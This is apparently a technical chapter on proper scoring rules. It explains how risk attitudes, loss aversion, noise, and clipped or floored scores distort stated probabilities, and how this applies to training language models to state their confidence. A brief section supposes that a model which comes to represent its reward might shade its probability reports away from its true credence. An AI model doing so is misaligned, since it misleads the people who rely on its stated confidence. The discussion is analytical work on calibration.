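Under this payment rule, a report above one half earns more if it rains. An extra cent is then worth less to a risk-averse forecaster on a wet day than on a dry one, so the ratio is below 1 and she reports lower odds than she believes. If her credence is between one half and 1, she won't report below one half. A report that low would earn more on a dry day, so the ratio would exceed 1 and the condition would require her to report higher odds than she believes. Her report therefore lies strictly between one half and her credence. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper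 Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove this for strictly proper rules that treat the two outcomes alike. They also prove that a more risk-averse forecaster moves her report further toward one half.

She shifts her report toward one half only because the two payments are equal there. A rule that treats the outcomes differently can shift her report toward another value. The flood rule from the previous section gives ln r − r if the flood comes and −r if it does not. These scores are equal only at r = 1, and at every lower report she scores worse if the flood comes than if it does not. She raises her report to reduce that risk. With u(x) = −e^(−x) and a credence of 0.10, she reports 0.28.

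For the same reason, rules that are equivalent for a risk-neutral forecaster can draw different reports from a risk-averse one. If the client adds a dollar to the payment for rain, whatever the report, the forecaster with square-root utility and a credence of 0.8 goes down from 0.74 to 0.68. Adding $10 to both payments brings her up to 0.796, because a square root is nearly straight over a small range far from zero. Multiplying all payments by 1,000 makes no difference with this utility function. With others it does. For the logarithmic rule multiplied by b, and u(x) = −e^(−αx), Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller's solution amounts to

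r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(1 + αb))

If αb = 1, the odds she reports are the square root of the odds she believes, so with a credence of 0.8 she reports 0.67. If the client cuts the stakes to a tenth, she reports 0.78 with the same credence.

Risk-seeking forecasters shift their reports in the opposite direction, toward 0 or 1. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, give the example of a forecaster with u(x) = e^(2.5x) and a credence of 0.5. An honest report guarantees her a payment of 0.75, but she prefers a riskier payment. Her best reports are 0.14 and 0.86, and she is indifferent between them. The honest report also satisfies the first-order condition, but it is a local minimum of expected utility. With a credence of 0.8, the same forecaster reports 0.98. Winkler and Murphy described both effects in 1970 for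 particular utility functions.

### More than two outcomes

With several outcomes, the condition becomes

rᵢ = pᵢ·u′(S(r, i)) / Σⱼ pⱼ·u′(S(r, j))

To get the report, multiply each probability by the value of an extra cent if that outcome occurs, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that risk aversion compresses the reported probabilities. If outcome i is more likely than outcome j, the ratio rᵢ/rⱼ stays above 1 but falls below pᵢ/pⱼ. Individual numbers can still move past an equal share. In their example, a forecaster with u(x) = −e^(−x) under the logarithmic rule has credences of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. She reports about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51, so the 0.30 rises past one third.

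Her report also depends on how the client divides up the possibilities. If she thinks three outcomes are equally likely, she reports one third for each. If the client asks only whether the first outcome will occur, she moves her report from one third toward one half.

Compression can mislead a client who assumes that the reported probabilities are the forecaster's credences. Suppose a project pays off under outcomes 1 and 2 but not under outcome 3. If the forecaster above thinks all three equally likely, she reports truthfully, and the client sees a 67% chance of a payoff. If her credences are instead 0.70, 0 and 0.30, she reports 0.60, 0 and 0.40. Her credence in a payoff is now higher, at 70%, but the client sees a lower chance, 60%.

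### Probability weighting and loss aversion

So far she has weighted each utility by her credence, as expected utility theory requires. People's choices often violate that theory. Rank-dependent utility, a common alternative, gives the better of two payments a weight w(p), where p is the probability of receiving it, and gives the worse payment a weight of 1 − w(p). For example, Kothiyal and colleagues use the curve w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65), which gives the better side of a fair coin flip a weight of only 0.45.

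When she reports above one half, she is paid more if it rains, so w(p) replaces p in the first-order condition. If u is linear, she reports w(p), which is 0.69 for a credence of 0.8. If u is the square root function, both distortions apply and she reports 0.64.

She reports exactly 0.5 whenever her credence is between about 0.43 and 0.57. Suppose it is 0.55. If she reports above 0.5, rain is the better-paid outcome and gets a weight of 0.49. If she reports below 0.5, dry weather is the better-paid outcome and gets a weight of 0.42. Both weights are below 0.5, so neither move is worthwhile. A smooth utility function alone can't have this effect. When the report is close to 0.5, the two payments are nearly equal and an extra cent is worth almost the same in either case, so even a credence of 0.51 moves the report slightly.

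Loss aversion can make the flat stretch much wider. Offerman and Palley (2015), in *Lossed in translation*, assume that a forecaster forms an expectation E of what her report will bring, and feels a shortfall λ times as strongly as an equal surplus. In the simplest version of their model, E is the level at which the two feelings balance. For a report above one half, this means

p · (S(r, 1) − E) = λ · (1 − p) · (E − S(r, 0))

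She picks the report with the highest E. Solving for E gives an average of the two scores, weighted by their probabilities after the worse score's probability is multiplied by λ. She therefore reports like a risk-neutral forecaster whose odds on the better-scoring outcome are her own divided by λ.

Offerman and Palley work through a case with λ = 2.4, a credence of 0.7 in rain and a score of 1 − 4(r − y)², which is zero for a report of 0.5 whether or not it rains. An honest report of 0.7 gives E = −0.17, a report of 0.6 gives −0.05, and 0.5 gives 0, so she reports 0.5. Her odds of 2.33 to 1, divided by 2.4, no longer favor rain. In general, every credence between 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ) leads to a report of one half, which here covers credences from 0.29 to 0.71. This happens because her utility has a kink at a score of zero, so any small move away from 0.5 exposes her to a loss that hurts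 2.4 times as much as an equal gain pleases.

### When there is no single credence

A forecaster with little evidence may think only that the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) represents such a belief as a set of probabilities. Each probability in the set gives its own expected score for any report, so she can be sure that one report is better than another only if it has a better expected score under every one of them.

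Under the Brier score, this rules out a report of 0.5, because 0.6 has a higher expected score whenever the chance of rain is 0.6 or more. It doesn't rank 0.65 against 0.75, because 0.65 has the higher expected score if the chance is 0.6, and 0.75 does if the chance is 0.8. No report from 0.6 to 0.8 is ruled out, and the scoring rule gives her no reason to choose one over another.

She needs a further principle. If she averages the endpoints, she reports 0.7. If she maximizes her worst expected score, she reports 0.6, the member of the set closest to one half. If the set runs from 0.4 to 0.7, she reports 0.5 by the same rule. A client who sees 0.5 can't tell this forecaster from one who is certain that a coin is fair.

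Asking for the whole interval doesn't solve the problem alone. Singh and colleagues cite several proofs that no ordinary fixed rule is strictly proper for sets of probabilities, and trace the difficulty to the forecaster's indecision. In their solution, the client tells her in advance the probability of using each of several methods for turning a set into a decision, such as averaging or assuming the worst. The score then depends on which method is drawn at random. Because any of them could be drawn, she does best by reporting the full set.

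### One report fits many credences

The table gives the best report under the payment 1 − (r − y)² for five kinds of reporter.

| Reporter | Credence 0.6 | Credence 0.8 | Credence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Risk-averse, u(x) = √x | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Risk-seeking, u(x) = e^(2.5x) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Probability weighting, linear u | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
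| Loss-averse, λ = 2.4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Read in the other direction, a report says little about the credence unless the client knows which row applies. Take a report of 0.74 and suppose that u(x) = −e^(−αx), where a larger α means more risk aversion. The first-order condition then gives

α = ln[(odds believed)/(odds reported)] / (2r − 1)

A report of 0.74 can maximize expected utility for forecasters with different credences. It does so for a risk-averse forecaster with a credence of 0.9 if α = 2.4, and for one with a credence of 0.8 if α = 0.7. A risk-neutral forecaster reports 0.74 only if that is her credence, while a risk-seeking forecaster with u(x) = e^(1.3x) reports it if her credence is 0.6.

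We can't tell from outcomes whether she reports her credences honestly either. Suppose it rains on 80% of the days for which she reports 0.74. She may have accurate credences and shade them, or she may honestly report credences that are too low. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller raise this problem for experiments in which people predict one another's moves in a game. People who overreact to recent moves could still give reports that look well calibrated, because risk aversion hides part of the overreaction.

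The client can learn more by changing the payments. Adding a one-dollar bonus if it rains doesn't change a risk-neutral forecaster's report, which still equals her credence, but it moves the report of the forecaster with square-root utility from 0.74 to 0.68. If the client assumes a form for u with one unknown parameter, reports under two payment schemes give two equations in two unknowns, the parameter and the credence. This works only if her credence is the same for both reports and she responds precisely to the change in payments.

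### Repairs and what they require

If the client knows u, he can correct for its effect on the report. Winkler proposed in 1969 to pay u⁻¹(S), the amount of money whose utility equals the score. A forecaster with square-root utility would receive the square of the original payment, $0.92 or $0.13 for a report of 0.8. Her utilities for these amounts are the original scores, 0.96 and 0.36, so honest reporting again maximizes her expected utility. The linear rule likewise becomes strictly proper for someone with logarithmic utility, because the logarithm of a linear payment is the logarithmic score.

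The repair itself distorts the report if the client has the wrong u. For example, a risk-neutral forecaster with a credence of 0.8 who receives the squared payments does best by reporting 1. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller add that any measurement of risk aversion is noisy, and that a person's emotional state can affect it. Correcting for utility also leaves probability weighting uncorrected. Carvalho proves that someone with rank-dependent utility who faces a rule tailored to u reports her decision weights, such as w(p), instead of her credences.

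Offerman and Palley tailor the rule to loss aversion in a similar way, by dividing all negative scores by a factor L. In the simplest version of their model, setting L = λ cancels the loss aversion exactly. They use an estimate of λ for the general population, so the client doesn't have to measure it for each forecaster. The rule is still somewhat wrong for anyone whose λ differs from the average.

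No fixed schedule of payments can make honest reporting optimal for every utility function u, as Schlag and van der Weele (2013) prove in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*. By the first-order condition, an honest report p is optimal only if u′(S(p, 1))/u′(S(p, 0)) has one particular value. Whenever the two payments differ, some other utility function gives a different ratio. The payments can be equal at one report but not at every report, because raising the report increases one payment and reduces the other.

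Rewarding the reporter with chances of winning a fixed prize avoids this problem. The statistician Cedric Smith illustrated the idea in 1961 with a diamond hidden in a lump of beeswax, where each piece of wax is a chance of getting the diamond. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) turns the idea into a general procedure, which works as follows for the probability of rain.

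1. The forecaster reports r, and the client observes the weather y.
2. The client draws a random number K, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
3. She wins the prize if (r − y)² is less than K, and otherwise gets nothing. Her chance of winning is therefore 1 − (r − y)².

Before she knows the weather, her overall chance of winning is her expected Brier score raised by 1:

Q(r) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

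Her expected utility is Q(r)·u(prize) + [1 − Q(r)]·u(nothing). Only two values of u appear, so she does best by making Q(r) as large as possible, however curved u is. If her credence is 0.8, reporting it honestly gives her an 84% chance of the prize, slightly more than she would get by reporting 0.74, which suited her when the payment was money. The method needs a bounded rule because a chance can't be less than zero. To use the logarithmic rule, which is unbounded, the client would have to forbid reports near 0 and 1.

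The method also removes probability weighting if the forecaster combines the two stages before applying w. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, consider a forecaster who first reduces the weather and the draw to the single chance Q(r) and then applies w. Since w is increasing, w(Q(r)) is highest where Q(r) is highest, so she reports her credence. If she instead applies w to the weather and then again to the draw, the distortion returns, because w(p) replaces p and w acts like a utility function on the chances of winning. The method also requires her to have definite probabilities and no other stake in the weather. Experiments on how well it works with real people have given mixed results.

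The client can also leave the payments alone and correct the reports afterwards. Offerman and colleagues (2009) developed this approach in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*. They first asked each person for reports on events with known probabilities, such as 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, and used the results as a conversion table. If someone reports 0.70 for an event with a known probability of 0.80, the client converts a later report of 0.70 about something unknown to a credence of 0.80. The client doesn't need to know whether the gap came from u or from w. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, had used the same example for an earlier version of the method.

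The conversion fails where the curve of reports is flat, because a report of 0.5 may match a range of known probabilities. Kothiyal and colleagues solve this by adding a fixed amount to the payment for rain, large enough that rain always pays at least as well as dry weather. The ranking of the two payments then never reverses, so the flat stretch disappears. The method still assumes that people treat the weather as they treat dice. Hossain and Okui object that both u and w may depend on the context, in which case a table built from dice gives the wrong correction for rain.

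### What a risk attitude could mean for a trained model

These results all concern someone who compares possible scores before choosing a report. A language model can be in a comparable position when a prompt describes a payment rule and asks for a probability. If the model's answers move toward one half as the stakes grow, or fall when the prompt adds a bonus for rain, they fit a concave u. "Risk-averse" then fairly describes the model's behavior under stated incentives, whatever produces that behavior internally. Researchers can test for it in the same way as in a person.

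The utility function u has no clear role when the score was only a training signal. Suppose the reward is 1 − (r − y)² and the training data contain many similar questions on which the event happens 80% of the time. The average reward is highest when the model outputs 0.8, and this calculation does not involve u. The model need not represent the rewards, let alone prefer a safe one to a risky one. If it later outputs 0.74 on such questions, the question of how risk-averse it is toward the training score has no clear meaning. Incomplete training or a poor fit to the data would explain the number without any attitude to risk.

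The training procedure can still introduce a curve. If the engineers train on the square root of that reward, the average is highest at 0.74, as it was for the forecaster. An algorithm that multiplies rewards by one factor when the event happens and another when it doesn't also changes the balance between the two outcomes, as the ratio of marginal utilities does in the first-order condition. In both cases, the distortion is part of the objective the engineers chose, and an outsider can find it by reading the code.

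A model might also come to represent its reward and choose outputs to obtain it. A risk attitude toward the score would then be a real property of the model. Training on the plain reward would discourage shading only weakly, since reporting 0.74 instead of 0.80 lowers the average reward by 0.0036 per question.

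## Derivation: what bounded and truncated scores lose

A bounded scoring rule can still be strictly proper. The Brier score never falls below −1, yet a forecaster with credence p who reports a different value r lowers her expected score by (r − p)², however close p is to 0 or 1. But the bound limits how much she can lose, and near 0 and 1 the loss becomes so small that she has little reason to report carefully.

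### When a rule is bounded

In the ticket picture, a rule is bounded exactly when the total weight of its tickets, ∫G″(c) dc, is finite, where G″(c) is the density of tickets at price c. Someone who reports 1 buys every ticket, and someone who reports 0 buys none. If it rains, a report of 1 beats a report of 0 by the profit on all the tickets, ∫(1 − c)G″(c) dc. If it stays dry, a report of 0 beats a report of 1 by the price of all the tickets, ∫c·G″(c) dc. These two gaps add up to the total weight, so both are finite exactly when the total weight is.

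Strict propriety requires only that every interval of prices have some weight, so the total weight can be finite. The Brier and spherical rules each have a total weight of 2. The logarithmic rule's total is infinite, because it has a weight of about 2.3 between the prices 0.001 and 0.01, another 2.3 between 0.0001 and 0.001, and so on.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, define a family of rules by the weights c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). Setting α = β = 1 gives half the Brier score, and α = β = 0 gives the logarithmic rule. The rules are bounded whenever α and β are both above 0. The rule with α = β = 0.1 is strictly proper, and its worst score is −9.9 by a formula in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026).

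If all scores must lie between −1 and 1, the slope of G stays between −2 and 2, a limit that *U-Calibration* (2023) also uses. The total weight is then at most 4, so a designer who puts more of it at some prices has less left for others.

### Weak incentives near 0 and 1

Suppose the forecaster thinks that a dam has a 0.001 chance of failing this year, and reports 0.01. Her expected losses are

- Brier: (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081
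- Logarithmic: 0.001 ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.0067

The two rules use different units, so it helps to compare each loss with a more familiar one. The expected loss from reporting 0.6 instead of 0.5 for a fair coin is 0.010 under the Brier score and 0.020 under the logarithmic rule. Overstating the dam's risk tenfold therefore loses less than a hundredth as much as the coin error under the Brier score, but a third as much under the logarithmic rule.

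Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, also use a probability of 0.001, close to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck the city. They note that the Brier score depends on absolute differences between forecasts, while the logarithmic score depends on relative differences. If an event's true probability is below one half, a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

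*The problem with the Brier score* goes too far in concluding that the Brier score can't be trusted to pick the better of two forecasts. In its example, the true probability is 1 in 1,000, and a forecast of 0 beats a forecast of 1 in 400. The forecast of 0 misleads people whose threshold for acting is between 0 and 0.001, while the forecast of 1 in 400 misleads people with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.0025. The second range is wider, and the Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, so the forecast of 0 scores better. The Brier score is the wrong rule if most people using the forecast have very low thresholds, as people living below a dam might.

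### Clipping the report

Programmers who use the logarithmic rule usually truncate it to avoid scores of minus infinity. One way is to clip the report, which means moving any report below 0.001 up to 0.001, and any report above 0.999 down to 0.999, before computing the score. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, did this when they trained language models to state their confidence in their answers. (The formula in their appendix clips only low reports, but their text describes both limits.)

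Clipping removes all the tickets priced below 0.001 or above 0.999. A forecaster with a credence of 0.0001 gets the same scores from reports of 0, 0.0001 and 0.001. Her honest report still ties for the best expected score, so the rule is proper but no longer strictly proper. A client who sees a report of 0 learns only that the forecaster's credence is at most 0.001. Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge the tie and argue that it is minor if the cut-off is small enough.

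Clipping can also be deliberate. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping forecasts to the range from a to b turns the Brier score into a measure of average loss over decision thresholds in that range, apart from a scale factor and a term that doesn't depend on the forecasts. For example, if doctors would never treat a patient whose risk is below 1%, clipping at 0.01 ignores only differences between forecasts that wouldn't affect whether they treat the patient.

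### Flooring the score

The other way is to set a minimum of ln 0.001 = −6.908 on the score itself. The rule is then no longer even proper, although the code looks almost the same. The table compares the two methods for the dam.

| Report | Clipped, dam fails | Clipped, dam holds | Floored, dam fails | Floored, dam holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.908 | −0.0010 | −6.908 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | −6.908 | −0.0010 | −6.908 | −0.0005 |
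| 0.001 | −6.908 | −0.0010 | −6.908 | −0.0010 |
| 0.002 | −6.215 | −0.0020 | −6.215 | −0.0020 |

With the floor, lowering a report from 0.001 to 0 costs nothing if the dam fails and still gains a little if it holds. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, which describes a method for training language models to forecast events, give this as a counterexample. They prove that a forecaster with a credence p below 0.001 does better by reporting 0 than by reporting p, and that she gains −(1 − p) ln(1 − p). The floor in fact distorts reports for credences up to about 0.0027:

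1. Among reports from 0 to 0.001, the best is 0, because the score for failure is constant and the score for holding is highest there.
2. From 0.001 to 0.999 the rule is the ordinary logarithmic rule. If p is at least 0.001, the best report in this range is p, so she only has to compare p with 0.
3. Reporting 0 gives her an expected score of p ln 0.001. Reporting p gives her p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).
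4. Reporting 0 is therefore better if p ln(p/0.001) < −(1 − p) ln(1 − p).
5. For small p, the right-hand side is almost exactly p. Dividing by p leaves ln(p/0.001) < 1, so p must be less than 0.001 × e, or about 0.0027.

Solving step 4 numerically gives 0.002715. Below that credence she reports 0, and just above it she reports her true credence, about 0.0027. For any small floor, she reports 0 for nonzero credences up to about 2.7 times the floor.

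She never gains more than about 0.001 by reporting 0 in this example, but the floor can distort reports more when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose a question has 101 possible answers, and she gives one of them a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.002. An honest report has an expected score of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.002 = −1.42. If she claims to be certain of the favorite, her expected score is 0.2 ln 0.001 = −1.38. The floored rule thus gives her a higher expected score for claiming certainty about an answer that she thinks has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

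Ye and colleagues used the Brier score, which needs no floor, for their main experiments. A designer who wants something close to the logarithmic rule can also keep its weights for probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 and hold the weight constant outside that range, instead of dropping it to zero. The total weight is then finite, so the score is bounded. The worst score is −7.9, which is 1 lower than with the floor. Every interval still has positive weight, so the rule stays strictly proper and honesty is the only best report at every credence.

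### What rounding does

Many people and language models report whole percentages. Under the Brier score, the best whole percentage is the one nearest to the credence, so a reporter with any credence below 0.005 reports 0%. Rounding to the nearest whole percentage raises the expected penalty by at most 0.005² = 0.000025.

Under the untruncated logarithmic rule, a reporter who gives an event any chance of happening avoids reporting 0%. Her best whole-percent report is 1% for every credence from just above 0 up to 0.0144, so a client can't tell a credence of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 100. If the designer clips reports at 0.001, a report of 0% is scored as 0.001 and becomes the best report for credences below 0.0039. So even when the reporter perfectly maximizes her expected score, what a 0% report implies about her credence depends on the rule.

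Coarser scales produce larger effects. The models in *Rewarding Doubt* gave their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. With reports clipped at 0.001 and 0.999, an expected-score maximizer would answer 10 for credences above 0.978 and 9 for those between 0.855 and 0.978. If the clip were at one in a million, it would answer 10 only for credences above 0.991. The clip changes which credences lead to a 10, even though no two answers on the scale receive the same score.

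### Why designers bound scores anyway

Clients have good reasons to avoid unlimited penalties. No forecaster can pay an infinite fine, and one surprising outcome can decide a comparison between forecasters. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, cite the economist Reinhard Selten's objection that after one wrong report of 0 or 1, a forecaster's average logarithmic score can never recover. They compared ten people on the same 21 questions about world events, and one who tended to make extreme forecasts came third under the Brier score but last under the logarithmic rule. Serafini and colleagues mention a similar complaint in earthquake forecasting, that a few observations can have too much influence on unbounded likelihood scores.

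Raghu and colleagues, who study language models on multi-step tasks, note that the models' stated confidences often cluster near 0.95 or 1.00. The researchers clip reports at one in a million before computing logarithmic scores. A failed task with a stated confidence of 1.00 then scores −13.8, about as much as 270 successful tasks lose in total at a confidence of 0.95.

Such outliers can also destabilize reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward affects the size of the update. They are less of a problem when engineers train a network directly on the score. The network usually computes r from its log-odds, and the slope of the logarithmic score with respect to the log-odds is y − r, whose magnitude never exceeds 1. The corresponding slope for the Brier score is 2(y − r)r(1 − r), which is only −0.002 if the network reports 0.999 and the event doesn't happen, so training on the Brier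 score corrects a confident error very slowly. A bound also matters when the reward includes credit for correct answers, because an unlimited penalty for misplaced confidence could outweigh that credit.

Others see the heavy penalties as a merit. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds that the logarithmic rule is good at exposing overconfident forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to clients who need to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

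### Rare catastrophes and the price of reweighting

That distinction matters in dam safety. A regulator responsible for 1,000 dams should expect about one failure a year if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, and about one a century if the chance is 1 in 100,000. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 1,000, and one forecaster reports that while a second reports 1 in 100,000. When a dam fails, their Brier scores are −0.998 and −1.000, and their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −11.5. The second forecaster's expected score is lower by about 0.000001 per dam under the Brier score and 0.0036 under the logarithmic rule.

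The logarithmic rule also identifies the better forecaster sooner, but not by much. For independent dams, the expected gap between the two forecasters' average scores reaches two standard errors after about 16,000 forecasts under the Brier score and about 6,500 under the logarithmic rule. Even the logarithmic rule needs enough forecasts to include six or seven failures, because no scoring rule can make up for a lack of them.

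The designer can strengthen the incentive where it is needed, most simply by raising the stakes. To make the forecaster lose one dollar in expectation by reporting 0.01 instead of her credence of 0.001, the client must multiply the Brier score by about 12,300. An honest forecaster then loses about $12,300 whenever a dam fails. Under the logarithmic rule, the multiplier is 148 and she loses about $1,030.

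The designer can instead move the weight, which Buja and colleagues call "tailoring" a rule to a threshold. Suppose the rule keeps the Brier score's total weight of 2 but has 99% of it at prices below 0.02. Reporting 0.01 with a credence of 0.001 then worsens the expected score by 0.0040, about 50 times as much as under the Brier score. But reporting 0.9 for a fair coin worsens it by only 0.0016, compared with 0.16 under the Brier score. The rule is still strictly proper, but it gives reporters little reason to be careful outside the chosen region. Merkle and Steyvers call such a rule "practically non-strict". In their example, with weights concentrated around 0.25, a forecaster who always reports 0.85 and one who always reports 0.5 get practically equal scores.

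Even with reweighting, a strong incentive to report small risks honestly requires a large penalty when the rare event happens. If the forecaster reports less than her credence p in a failure, she scores better whenever the dam holds, so any loss must come from the cases where it fails. Her expected loss is at most p times the gap between the best and worst scores for a failure. If that gap is 1 and her credence is 0.001, reporting 0 lowers her expected score by at most 0.001 under any proper rule. To raise that loss to 0.01, the designer needs a gap of at least 10.

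## Derivation: what happens when the reporter does not find the maximum

Small errors make little difference to a reporter's expected score in the middle of the scale as well. Under the Brier score, the forecaster loses 0.0025 in expectation by reporting 0.75 instead of 0.7, which is hard to notice because her score depends so much on the weather. The expected gap between the two reports' scores reaches two standard errors only after about 1,340 forecasts. For an error of 0.1, it takes about 340.

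Every strictly proper rule with a smooth G has this flat top, because the slope of the expected score, (p − r)G″(r), is zero at r = p. A small error e therefore lowers the expected score by roughly ½G″(p)e². A larger G″ steepens the curve, but halving an error still cuts the loss to about a quarter. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973), a technical report on how experimenters reward their subjects, concluded that the maxima of proper scoring rules are "inevitably quite flat".

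Flatness also limits how hard a forecaster will work on her credence before she reports it. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020), she predicts tomorrow's flip of a biased coin, and can flip it today as often as she likes, with a fixed deduction from her score for each flip. Suppose the deduction is 0.0001 on the Brier scale and she starts out thinking every bias equally likely. After n flips, her remaining uncertainty about the bias worsens her expected score by 1/(6(n + 2)). If she fixes the number of flips in advance, she should stop at 39, with a typical error of 0.06. She then reports her credence honestly, but it is only a rough estimate of the coin's bias. Proper rules differ in how much of this work they induce, and the paper derives an index that ranks them by the error that remains when the deduction per flip is small.

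### A noisy reporter

Now suppose the forecaster has a definite credence but doesn't find the top of the curve exactly. A common model of such a person, the softmax or logit model, makes her likelier to give better reports than worse ones. The probability that she reports r is proportional to

exp(expected score of r / b)

The number b measures the noise. As b shrinks toward zero, she becomes an expected-score maximizer, and as b grows, all reports become equally likely.

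Under the Brier score, the expected score is −(r − p)² plus a term that doesn't depend on r. Her reports therefore follow a normal curve centered on p with variance b/2, cut off at 0 and 1. For a credence of 0.95 and b = 0.02, the curve is centered on 0.95 and has variance 0.01 before the cutoff.

1. The variance is 0.01, so the standard deviation is 0.1.
2. The upper limit of 1 lies half a standard deviation above the center. It removes 31% of the curve, all of it on the high side.
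3. The average of the rest is 0.95 − 0.1 × 0.352/0.691 = 0.90, where 0.352 is the height of the standard normal curve at 0.5 and 0.691 is the share of the curve below the limit.

If it rains on 95% of such days, the reporter's credence is right, and reports near 0.95 are still her most likely ones. But an analyst who compares that frequency with her average report will call her underconfident. The noise lowers her expected score by less than 0.01 per forecast. The table gives her average report for other credences and noise levels.

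| Credence | b = 0.005 | b = 0.02 | b = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The same noise can look like overconfidence if the analyst sorts the days by report, as a calibration check does. Suppose the reporter's credence is 0.6 on half the days and 0.8 on the other half, both correct, and b is again 0.02. When she reports 0.9, her credence is almost always 0.8, so it rains on only about 80% of those days.

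Under the logarithmic rule, her reports follow a beta distribution with mean (p + b)/(1 + 2b). This mean is closer to one half than p is, unless p is exactly one half. Under the Brier score, by contrast, the shift is noticeable only near the ends of the scale. With b = 0.06, a credence of 0.95 again gives an average report of 0.90.

Noise and risk aversion can both pull the average report toward one half, but raising the stakes changes their effects differently. For the noisy forecaster, quadrupling every payment has the same effect as dividing b by four. If her credence is 0.95, this raises her average report under the Brier score from 0.90 to 0.94. A risk-averse forecaster with u(x) = −e^(−αx) moves further toward one half when the stakes go up.

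### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

A similar formula describes a common way of training language models. In reinforcement learning, engineers often penalize the model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty is b times the relative entropy (KL divergence) of the new policy with respect to the reference.

Consider questions on which the event happens with frequency p. Let A(r) be the average score for printing the number r, π₀(r) the reference policy's probability of printing it, and π(r) the new policy's. The training objective is

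Σ π(r)A(r) − b Σ π(r) ln[π(r)/π₀(r)]

and the policy that maximizes it is

π*(r) = π₀(r) · exp(A(r)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof:

1. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives A(r) = b ln[π*(r)/π₀(r)] + b ln Z.
2. Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves b ln Z − b Σ π(r) ln[π(r)/π*(r)].
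3. The last sum is the relative entropy of π with respect to π*. It is zero if π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximum.

If the reference policy prints every number equally often, π* is the noisy reporter. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) places both in one class of near-rational decision makers. The formula holds whether the reward comes from human ratings or an automatic check (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

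Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(reward/b) as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues consider this a fault because it destroys the variety of the model's text. But when the output is a stated probability, the engineers want the model to always print p, and the penalty prevents this.

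Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the reference model is 99 times as likely to print 0.9 as 0.7. Printing 0.7 gives a better average Brier score by 0.04, but with b = 0.02 the trained model still prints 0.9 about 13 times as often as 0.7. The two become equally likely only when b falls to 0.0087. If the reference model's reports instead follow a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1, then with b = 0.02 the trained model's reports center halfway between 0.9 and the true frequency (ignoring the limits at 0 and 1). They center around 0.8 for events that happen 70% of the time and 0.7 for events that happen half the time.

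That pull does no harm if the reference model behaves well. *CARE-RFT* (2026) uses a modified penalty that strongly resists lowering the probability of outputs the reference model rates as likely, and credits this penalty with preserving the base model's calibration during training. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a forecasting model without the penalty because it would have balanced forecast quality against closeness to the reference policy.

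### Starting habits that survive without a penalty

A model can keep earlier patterns of behavior even when the objective does not favor them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three open-weight models to answer mathematics problems and state their confidence in each answer. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated confidences clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

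Wang and colleagues trace the persistence of this habit to the way reinforcement learning updates a policy. Suppose the model chooses among a fixed list of numbers, and each number has an adjustable weight that determines its probability. The slope of the average reward with respect to the weight of number i is

πᵢ × (average reward for number i − average reward overall)

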